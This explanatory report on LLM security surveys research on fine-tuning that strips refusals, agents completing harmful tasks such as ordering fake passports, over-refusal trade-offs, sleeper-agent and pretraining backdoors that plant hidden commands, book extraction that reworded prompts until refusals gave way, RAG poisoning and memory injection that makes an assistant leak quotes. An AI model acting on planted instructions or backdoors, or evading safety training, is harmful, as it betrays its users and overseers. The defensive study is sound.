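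They first fine-tuned on Alpaca, a common collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second harmless collection, Dolly, had a similar effect. Hostile training did far more damage. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%. (A later section deals with deliberately poisoned training data.)

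Qi, Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons why training on harmless data weakens refusals. The model may forget its earlier safety training as its weights change, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. Mixing refusals into the new data partly restored the model's safety. With 500 safety examples added to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still well above the original 5.5%.

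The 2024 work on shallow safety training suggested a more precise repair. If refusals depend mainly on the opening tokens, fine-tuning should leave those tokens nearly as they were. Qi and colleagues therefore multiplied the training signal at each token by a weight:

w_t = 2σ( β_t · [ log π_aligned( y_t ) − log π_new( y_t ) ] )

Both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When fine-tuning starts, the new model and the original are identical, so the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the new model starts to give a token more probability than the original does, the bracket becomes negative and the weight falls towards zero. A larger β_t makes it fall faster. The researchers used much larger values of β_t for the first five tokens than for the rest.

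After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests without the constraint and 4.6% with it. After fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the rates were 23.4% and 3.2%, and the constraint lowered the quality score only from 51.7 to 50.1. It had a larger effect on school mathematics, where it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost almost none of its refusals on the harmless tasks even without the constraint, so this loss depends on the model as well as the data.

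A provider can impose this constraint on customers who use its fine-tuning service, but someone with a downloaded copy can use any training method. In their 2026 survey, Natanzi and Tang still list fine-tuning that removes safeguards among the weaknesses of this stage. They recommend repeating safety tests to catch lost safeguards, so Marlow should test its fine-tuned model rather than rely on results for the model it bought.

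### From chat to tools

A model can also refuse less once it has tools, even if its weights haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on harmful requests in a chat window and as an agent that operated a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that attacks succeeded for 12% of the requests in chat and for 74% when the browser agent was simply asked directly. A set of jailbreaks raised the agent's rate to 100%. In Chiang and colleagues' tests, the model refused every malicious task in chat but failed to refuse 46.6% of them as a web agent.

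*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of this kind, with 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight tools. In one, the user asks the agent to find a forger online and order a fake passport by email. Scoring is based mostly on fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right functions in the right order, so a model must both agree to the task and complete it to get a high score.

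Many leading models complied with a large number of these tasks without a jailbreak. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports a harm score of 82.2% for Mistral Large 2. An agent earns partial credit for completing some of a task's steps, so this score isn't the share of tasks completed. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that safety training for chat may not fully transfer to agents. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation if most of the safety examples were conversations.

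The gap may be temporary, since developers can also teach refusals with examples of tool use. The AgentHarm tasks are fairly easy, and the tools only imitate real ones, so the scores don't show how much damage an agent could do in practice. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, which date from 2024. But the problem remained in 2025, when Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the success rate of attacks by 1.6 on average, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security*. A buyer who wants to know what an agent will refuse has to test it with its tools connected.

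### Harmful content and missing authority

Even if developers solved all these problems, and a model declined every request for harmful content in any format and with any tools, Marlow's price list would still be at risk. Ruth might ask the assistant to send the list to the firm's accountant, and an email from the supplier might ask it to send the list to the supplier. The resulting function calls would differ only in the address. Sending the file is ordinary office work in the first case and theft in the second, because Ruth has the right to order it and the supplier doesn't.

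Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Securing an application also requires determining whether a particular person may perform a particular action on a particular file, and on whose behalf. That depends on facts such as Ruth's job and the accountant's contract, which the request may not mention. Even if it does, the supplier can write the same words. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

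Training a model to rank instructions by role addresses the problem more directly than refusal training does, because it teaches the model to consider where an instruction came from. Researchers can easily confuse that skill with the ability to recognise harm. A model that ignores an injected instruction to steal passwords may have recognised the theft without noticing that the instruction came from an outsider.

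Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind designed the test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* to separate knowing what attackers usually want from recognising what the user didn't ask for. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker wants a tool call that is unrelated to the user's task and need not be harmful. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and text in the booking tool's reply tries to make the agent record a health measurement. Recording a health measurement is harmless, so knowing about typical attacks is little help, and the agent has to recognise that the user never asked for it. A later section gives the results of attacks on current models.

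Harmful tasks can also consist entirely of innocent steps. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example from Glukhov and colleagues (2024), in which the steps are listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. An administrator might do any of these routinely, but someone who uses them together against the files' owner is carrying out a ransomware attack. If the requests arrive in separate sessions, the model never has the whole plan in its context window. Even if all three steps are there, they might be part of a legitimate move to encrypted storage. A model that refused every step that could be part of an attack would be useless for administration. The application can still check whether the account is allowed to delete those files.

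### The cost of refusing too much

Developers could try to compensate by making a model more cautious, but it would then refuse more legitimate work. Natanzi and Tang list both refusing too much and refusing too little as risks of post-training.

Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals can block many harmless requests. Suppose an office sends its assistant 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It would refuse 9 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. If making the model more cautious raised those rates to 100% and 3%, it would refuse one more harmful request and about 200 more harmless ones. That would probably be a bad trade for an assistant that only drafts letters, but it could be a good one if the extra harmful request might lead to someone's death.

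Training against a known attack can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look similar. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request when it came in the same role-play format as the attacks. In AgentHarm, the harmless counterpart to ordering a fake passport is finding the consulate's official website and reporting a lost passport by email. Both tasks require searching the web and sending an email, so a model that refused to send any email about passports would fail to help a traveller who had lost one.

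### Harmful requests from people with permission

Permission checks also miss some harmful requests. Suppose a Marlow employee is allowed to read customer records and send mail in the firm's name. He asks the assistant to tell recent customers that the firm's bank details have changed, and gives his own account number. A permission check would approve every step. The firm could require a second person to approve any message about bank details, but only if someone had anticipated this fraud.

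A well-aligned model might recognise the fraud from the request itself and decline to write the letters, even without a rule against them. It might also refuse when an employee with full access asks for a harassment campaign or a forged reference. A separate model could also check the assistant's output, but Wei and colleagues warn that a less capable model may miss what a more capable one understands. The employee might still find wording that gets past the refusal. But if the assistant had no refusal training and the firm relied only on his permissions, his first plain request would get the letters sent.

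## What can be planted in training data, and what can leak out of it?

Developers choose the examples for refusal training, but they choose very little of the text used in pretraining. That text amounts to billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from public web pages, which anyone can publish. Data poisoning means placing material in this text, or in any later training set, to change what the model does. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters, is present, so the model can pass every test that leaves out the trigger.

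### How outside text gets into a model

Much of the pretraining text comes from web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In later stages, developers train on instructions and answers from contractors, ratings of the model's responses, and any records a customer supplies for fine-tuning. If a developer trains on users' ratings, anyone with an account can slightly influence the model.

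*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often manually check the datasets used after pretraining, which nobody can do for a pretraining corpus. But an attacker who gets past those checks can succeed with few examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Wan and colleagues (2023), who used as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative, and Rando and Tramèr (2023), who planted a backdoor through human preference ratings.

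For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get material into the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures. Users download the pictures themselves. If the owner of an address has let the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and serve something else to everyone who downloads the dataset afterward.

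Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 41,000 of 408 million, by spending $60 on lapsed domains. They bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests, which included more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

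Their second attack makes malicious edits to Wikipedia pages just before the pages are copied. Training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The snapshot software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given page. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot, even though volunteers revert many malicious edits on the live site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia was vulnerable to this attack, though they didn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit.

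Dataset maintainers can prevent the first attack by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each file, so that downloaders can discard any file that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets began doing this after the researchers warned them. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested reading pages in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release until moderators' corrections can be added.

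These fixes don't help with a general web crawl, which has no trusted original and no moderators. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page would reach the training set:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)
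= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

This is about 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of a recent open training corpus (0.067% of documents). The same method ruled out web advertisements, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract. Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in archived pages, rather than posting on live sites, and ran the result through extraction and filtering software. Their first factor counts every page with a comment system, so logins and moderators would reduce the estimate.

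### Why the number of documents matters more than the share

Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, often 0.1%. This makes large models look safer, because the attacker would have to plant more text in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, however large the corpus.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the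 model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability of each token in a text. It is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

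The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 20 × 13 billion = 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share was 0.0035%. The poison was therefore about 22 times more diluted in the largest model, yet it worked about as well. If the attack required 0.1% of the larger corpus, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

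An attacker needs a nearly constant number of planted documents, so a larger corpus offers more places to plant them without requiring more work. At Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. They consider that much spam within the reach of automated posting.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused when the trigger was missing, so a developer who tested it with ordinary harmful requests would not have noticed the backdoor.

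The pretraining result is narrower than it first appears. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and an attacker gains little from it beyond making a product useless on certain inputs. Souly and colleagues did not test whether complicated behaviour needs more documents, or whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The largest model they tested was also small by commercial standards.

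### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden harmful behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour persisted through the usual safety methods, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tried adversarial training, which uses inputs that provoke the bad behaviour to train it away. This sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger for the behaviour more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and someone who can only post on the web has no access to the fine-tuning stage.

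Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the web data used for pretraining. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models to be helpful and harmless. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. Models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, revealed text from their context windows, or favoured a chosen product or false fact. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

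The fourth attack planted a trigger that switched off refusals, and ordinary safety training overwrote it. Among these attacks, this is the best evidence that later training can undo earlier poisoning. But Zhang and colleagues say the attack may have failed because their lightly trained models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. When the trigger was present, the models often answered harmful requests with nonsense.

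In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied harmful actions rather than harmful text. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, again with up to 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. This later training included safety examples and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

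One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at Anthropic. The table gives the attack success rate after all training, measured as the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

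| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

A single attempt would succeed less often. On ordinary command-line tasks without a trigger, the models never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on capability tests.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. When they imitated a chat, with the trigger in the request and the command in the answer, the success rate on the largest model was only 3.2% with file paths and zero with rare characters. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can easily replace a habit of answering in a certain way, but leaves a false belief in place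 because nothing in the clean data contradicts it. Refusal training would also leave the belief in place, because the user's request is innocent.

With 0.0005% of the training data poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the largest model still produced the command for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a model anything harder than producing gibberish. The comparison is limited, though, because the two experiments used different models and the second used much shorter documents.

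An attacker with access to fine-tuning can do better. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), one backdoor planted in a 7-billion-weight agent worked in 100% of triggered tests at first, 40% after clean fine-tuning and 44% after reinforcement learning. A version designed to persist finished at 81%. A firm that downloads a ready-made agent and trains it further on its own clean data therefore shouldn't count on that training to remove a backdoor. (A later section covers tampered model files.)

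Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that they were throughout, and expect the same of commercial models, which they could not afford to test. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between competing brands and found the opposite after fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while their 709-million-weight model kept less than 15%. The studies differed in the behaviours they tested and in the later training, so neither trend is strong evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

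Searching the training text for the bad behaviour may not help either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used less than 0.005% of the training tokens to teach models secret responses to secret prompts, even though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the corpus. They meant this as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone had trained on it. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, because the attack must eventually produce a command, whatever triggered it.

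### What a model memorises

Models can also leak their training data. A model has memorised a passage when its weights give that exact passage a very high probability, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements showing that extractable memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the data. Repetition isn't always necessary, since Natanzi and Tang list rare strings as well as duplicated ones among those that models can leak.

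The usual test, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it, takes 100 tokens from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The chance of this is a product of 50 probabilities:

p(z_51 … z_100 | z_1 … z_50) = Π p(z_t | z_1 … z_{t−1}), for t = 51 to 100

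If the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.99, it would reproduce the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, the rate falls to about 0.5%. A single test would probably miss the passage at that rate, but someone who repeated the query a few hundred times would probably get it.

A match doesn't always prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an extreme example: a chatbot asked to repeat a passage already in its prompt will do so whether or not it trained on that passage. The paper recommends running the same test on comparable text that the model wasn't trained on, to find out how much it can copy or guess.

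Extraction also works on some commercial products. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Two models complied at once. The other two refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They then measured how much of the book each model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

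| Model | Altered instructions needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which limited the leak but doesn't show how much of the book remained in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against reading the figures as a ranking. They had also mostly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily, and even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four. The results are strong evidence that safeguards on commercial models could fail to contain memorised text. But a famous novel probably appears many times in a web crawl, so the results are much weaker evidence about a private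 letter that appeared there once.

### Private data outside the training set

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates and personal details before training. These steps don't protect Marlow's price list, because it was never in the training data. The assistant retrieves the list from the shared folder, so the model can repeat it without having memorised it.

Natanzi and Tang argue that a defence against memorisation can't make up for a search system that returns documents to people who shouldn't see them. Marlow has to check who is asking before the search returns anything. It also has to control who can add files, since a poisoned document store can change answers without any training.

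If Marlow fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence, the model may memorise some of the letters, and folder permissions would not protect those copies. Everyone who uses the model could try to extract them, including staff who never had access to the originals. Deleting a letter from the folder would no longer be enough, because a copy might remain in the weights.

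## How do retrieval and memory let outsiders write into the prompt?

Text in a document store or saved memory reaches the model much more directly than poisoned training text, which has to survive filtering, pretraining and later fine-tuning before it can affect a user. The application copies the stored text into the context window, sometimes minutes after somebody wrote it, without changing the model's weights.

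### From a shared folder to the context window

Marlow's assistant prepares the shared folder before anyone asks a question. Software splits each file into chunks, perhaps a paragraph long, because a whole contract covers too many subjects to match one question well. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors with the text.

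When Ruth asks when the oak will arrive, the application converts her question into a vector q and compares it with the vector c of each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The application takes the k highest-scoring chunks. Some products then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the candidates. The application pastes the chosen chunks into the context window. The scores below are invented.

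| Chunk | Written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Changes to oak deliveries", in a file uploaded by a client | Client | 0.91 |
| This month's delivery schedule | Marlow staff | 0.84 |
| Notes of a call with the supplier | Marlow staff | 0.79 |
| The supplier's delivery terms | Supplier | 0.76 |

If k is 3, the retriever ranks the client's chunk first and leaves out the supplier's own terms. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted document can displace genuine evidence in this way before the model follows any instruction. Even a model that ignored the client's text would have to answer without the supplier's terms.

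The score measures only similarity, so the second column of the table doesn't affect it. A database can store each chunk's author, but the application often drops this information when it pastes all the chunks under one heading. The model then receives the client's claim and the staff schedule with no label to distinguish their sources.

### Planting a false answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted text needs in order to change an answer. The search has to return it among the top k (the retrieval condition), and it then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The attacker chooses M questions, Q_1 to Q_M, with a false answer R_i for each, and looks for the set of planted texts Γ that produces as many of the false answers as possible:

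max over Γ of (1/M) Σ 1[ LLM( Q_i, E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ) ) = R_i ]

Here D is the original store, and E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the search returns once the store contains the planted ones. The term 1[…] is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can't read the store or send questions to the model.

This is too hard to solve directly, so the researchers built each text from two parts, one for each condition. A language model wrote a short passage supporting the false answer. In the simpler version of the attack, the other part was the target question itself, because an exact copy is the closest possible match.

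PoisonedRAG tested stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, planting five texts for each of 100 target questions per store. With Google's PaLM 2, 97%, 99% and 91% of those questions got the false answer. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the share was between 94% and 100%. The size of the store hardly matters, because a planted text competes only with the texts closest to the question. Ordinary use would reveal very little of the attack. Among 1,000 other questions, the planted texts affected the search results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers.

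Both conditions mattered. On the smallest store, planting only the question got it retrieved every time but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Planting the false passage without the question did so 69% of the time.

However, the main test favoured the attacker. With five planted texts and k set to 5, nearly all the retrieved text was false, and the prompt told the model to answer from that text, so giving a false answer was close to following instructions. The questions also had short factual answers, and the models are several generations old. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that used only one planted text per question and still outperformed earlier methods.

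Zou and colleagues tried four defences:

- Rewording the question before searching lowered the three success rates only to 87%, 93% and 79%.
- Rejecting text with high perplexity failed because the planted passages were about as fluent as the genuine ones.
- Removing duplicates changed nothing, since every planted text was different.
- Retrieving 50 texts, so that only about a tenth were false, still left a success rate of 41% on one set of questions.

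None of these defences checks whether a statement is true or who made it. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text wouldn't help much either, because a false delivery date isn't a command.

### Stores with more filtering

Real products often include steps between the store and the model that this experiment left out. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added chunking and a reranker to the pipeline, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. They attribute the drop to chunking, which can split a planted document so that no single piece both matches the question and answers it, and to reranking, which ranks passages higher when they make sense by themselves. The drop is surprisingly large, given that Zou and colleagues' false passages were only about 30 words long and would fit inside many chunks, so it may partly reflect how Nie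 and colleagues reproduced the attack.

Nie and colleagues then weakened this protection by writing new texts designed to survive both steps, using open models similar to the ones in the target system. The attack's success rate rose to 89–96%, and it still worked on 65–86% of questions against four published defences.

Such figures depend on what counts as success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 questions and scored the same answers from a small Llama model in two ways. String matching, which counts any answer containing the attacker's words as a success, gave 60. A second model, used to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim, counted 35 successes and labelled 9 uncertain. With TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and tries to resolve contradictions between them, string matching still gave 60 successes, but the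 judge model counted only 11. Many of the defended answers had mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it.

Two simpler defences did badly. An instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one passage was false, but none when all five were, probably because there were no normal passages left to compare them with.

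TrustRAG looks much weaker in Nie and colleagues' tests, where 68–79% of attacks got past it. Their attack was stronger than the one Dahal and Xiong used. But if Nie and colleagues measured success by matching strings, some of those successes may have been answers that rejected the false claim. Neither paper shows how often the stronger attack would produce answers that endorse the false claim. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that in RAG Security Bench, which compared 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, combinations of defences worked better than single ones but left some risk.

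For Marlow, the simplest protection is to keep outsiders' files out of the main folder the assistant searches. Clients could upload drawings to a separate folder, which the assistant would search only when Ruth asked about that client. The assistant would then not have retrieved the false delivery dates when she asked about oak. This wouldn't help if a staff member copied the client's text into the main folder.

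### Search that ignores who is asking

A document store can also leak when nobody has planted anything in it. The software that builds the index needs to read every folder it covers, so the index may contain the payroll as well as the brochures. If the search doesn't check the user's permissions, it may retrieve colleagues' wages when an apprentice asks what experienced joiners earn. Marlow's system prompt tells the assistant not to discuss salaries, but by then the wages are already in the context window, and they stay private only if the model follows that instruction.

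To enforce permissions, the database records who may open each original file, and the application searches only chunks from files the apprentice may open. It has to apply this filter before taking the top k chunks. If it took the top three and then deleted the forbidden ones, he might get nothing, even if the fourth and fifth were useful and open to him.

Such checks can fail when the database uses a copy of the permissions. If Ruth restricts a folder on Monday and the copy updates on Friday, the search can leak the folder's contents for four days. The checks also can't correct the permissions on a folder that Ruth shared too widely. They don't prevent poisoning either, since the whole staff may be allowed to read the client's false delivery dates.

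### Text recovered from embeddings

The search depends on each vector preserving much of its passage's meaning, so the vectors can reveal the documents' contents. Because they look like meaningless numbers, a firm might store them with an outside host under weaker protection than the files. Someone with a copy of the vectors could run a guess, such as "Marlow will cut two jobs in spring", through the same embedding model and check whether any stored vector came close. Natanzi and Tang list this kind of nearest-neighbour leak among the privacy risks of retrieval.

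Embedding inversion goes further by training a model to generate text from vectors, which may recover the wording or only the gist. In Singh and colleagues' example, the eavesdropper exploited the same property to reconstruct personal data from intercepted search queries. Permission checks on the search don't prevent this, because the attacker never uses the search. Marlow would have to guard the vectors as closely as the files and delete a file's vectors whenever it deletes the file.

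### How a memory outlasts its source

Memory can bring text back in later sessions without anyone searching for it or fetching it. Depending on the product, the user may have to ask for something to be saved, or the model may decide that it is worth keeping and call a function that stores it. Some agents automatically save every completed task. Microsoft (2026) describes assistants that keep preferences, details of past projects and explicit rules, such as a request to cite sources. When a new session starts, the application may add all the saved notes to the context window, or search them and add the ones closest to the user's request.

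Suppose Ruth asks Marlow's assistant to summarise an enquiry from a builder. Near the end, the email mentions that Marlow's bookkeeper now wants a copy of every quote, and gives an address. The assistant summarises the enquiry correctly. It also saves a note:

`Marlow copies all quotes to its bookkeeper at [address].`

Three weeks later, Ruth asks the assistant to send a quote to a different customer. The application adds the note to the context window, beside the one about how she signs her name, and the assistant also sends a copy of the quote to the competitor's address in the note.

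The builder's email is no longer in the context window, so nothing there shows that the claim came from a stranger. The assistant recorded the claim in its note as a fact about the firm, in its own words. Deleting the email wouldn't remove the note. Ruth would also have trouble tracing the leak, because her request was normal and she had no reason to connect it with an enquiry she read three weeks earlier.

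### Writing to memory by asking questions

An attacker may be able to plant memories just by using the product. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that save past requests and the reasoning used to answer them. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records and uses them as worked examples. The researchers assume that all users share one memory and that the attacker can only ask questions and read the answers.

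The MINJA attack makes the agent treat a request about one thing as a request about another. In the medical test, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange to memory. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the claim each time. The agent follows its earlier records and keeps substituting B for A, until the saved requests look ordinary. When someone else asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records and may return B's prescription.

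The tests covered a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests led the agent to produce the planted reasoning, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim's item went wrong in the way the attacker intended. The share of later requests that went wrong this way ranged from 57.0% for patient identities to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

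The memories in these tests were very small, which probably helped the attack. The medical agent started with four records, and the researchers mixed 15 attack requests with 50 harmless ones. Raising the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on patient identities from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% in the other two settings, so a fuller memory doesn't reliably weaken the attack.

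Giving each user a separate memory would remove the route that MINJA uses. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could still take over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking questions. Separate memories wouldn't have protected Ruth, though, because the false note entered her own memory through an email she had asked the assistant to read.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

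The clearest evidence from real products concerns advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting hidden requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance, law and security.

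Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools advertised as improving a website's presence in "AI memory". A visitor who clicked such a button on a financial blog might later ask the assistant for investment advice without knowing that the button had told it to favor the blog. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers leave there.

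These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier reported behaviour in its own Copilot. The report shows that companies wanted to influence assistants' memories, but not how many recommendations changed.

More hostile uses still seem rare. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT firm Conscia, says most demonstrations come from security researchers, which gives organisations time to prepare. He expects attackers to adopt poisoned memories later to keep influencing a system quietly, since no malicious program has to keep running. Cases may also go unnoticed, because a false memory can cause damage weeks after the session that created it.

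### Checking what gets saved

Kasabji recommends that every memory carry a record of where it came from and when. With such a label, Marlow's application could refuse to save anything from an outside email, and the note about the bookkeeper would never have existed. The cost is that the assistant would also forget a genuine change to the supplier's opening hours. A label gives less protection if the application merely shows it to the model, which may ignore it. (A later section covers software that tracks labels through an agent's work and enforces rules based on them.)

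Labels would also miss the buttons that Microsoft found. Their pre-filled message arrives in the box where the user types, so the application would probably record the user as the source. To catch it, the application would have to record that the text came from a link, or ask the user before saving anything.

If the assistant asked before each save, Ruth could stop the false note, but she might approve it because a bookkeeper could plausibly want copies of quotes. She would be more likely to catch it if the request also showed her the sentence in the builder's email. Microsoft's Copilot lets users view and delete saved memories, but that helps only if they check them before the assistant acts on a false one.

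A second model can screen requests before they reach memory. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. With a prompt written for the medical attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on one set of patient records, but none of the 135 against the shopping agent. With a prompt to flag anything risky, it caught 123 on the same patient records and 53 in the shopping test. However, it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients, which is too many for a hospital to tolerate.

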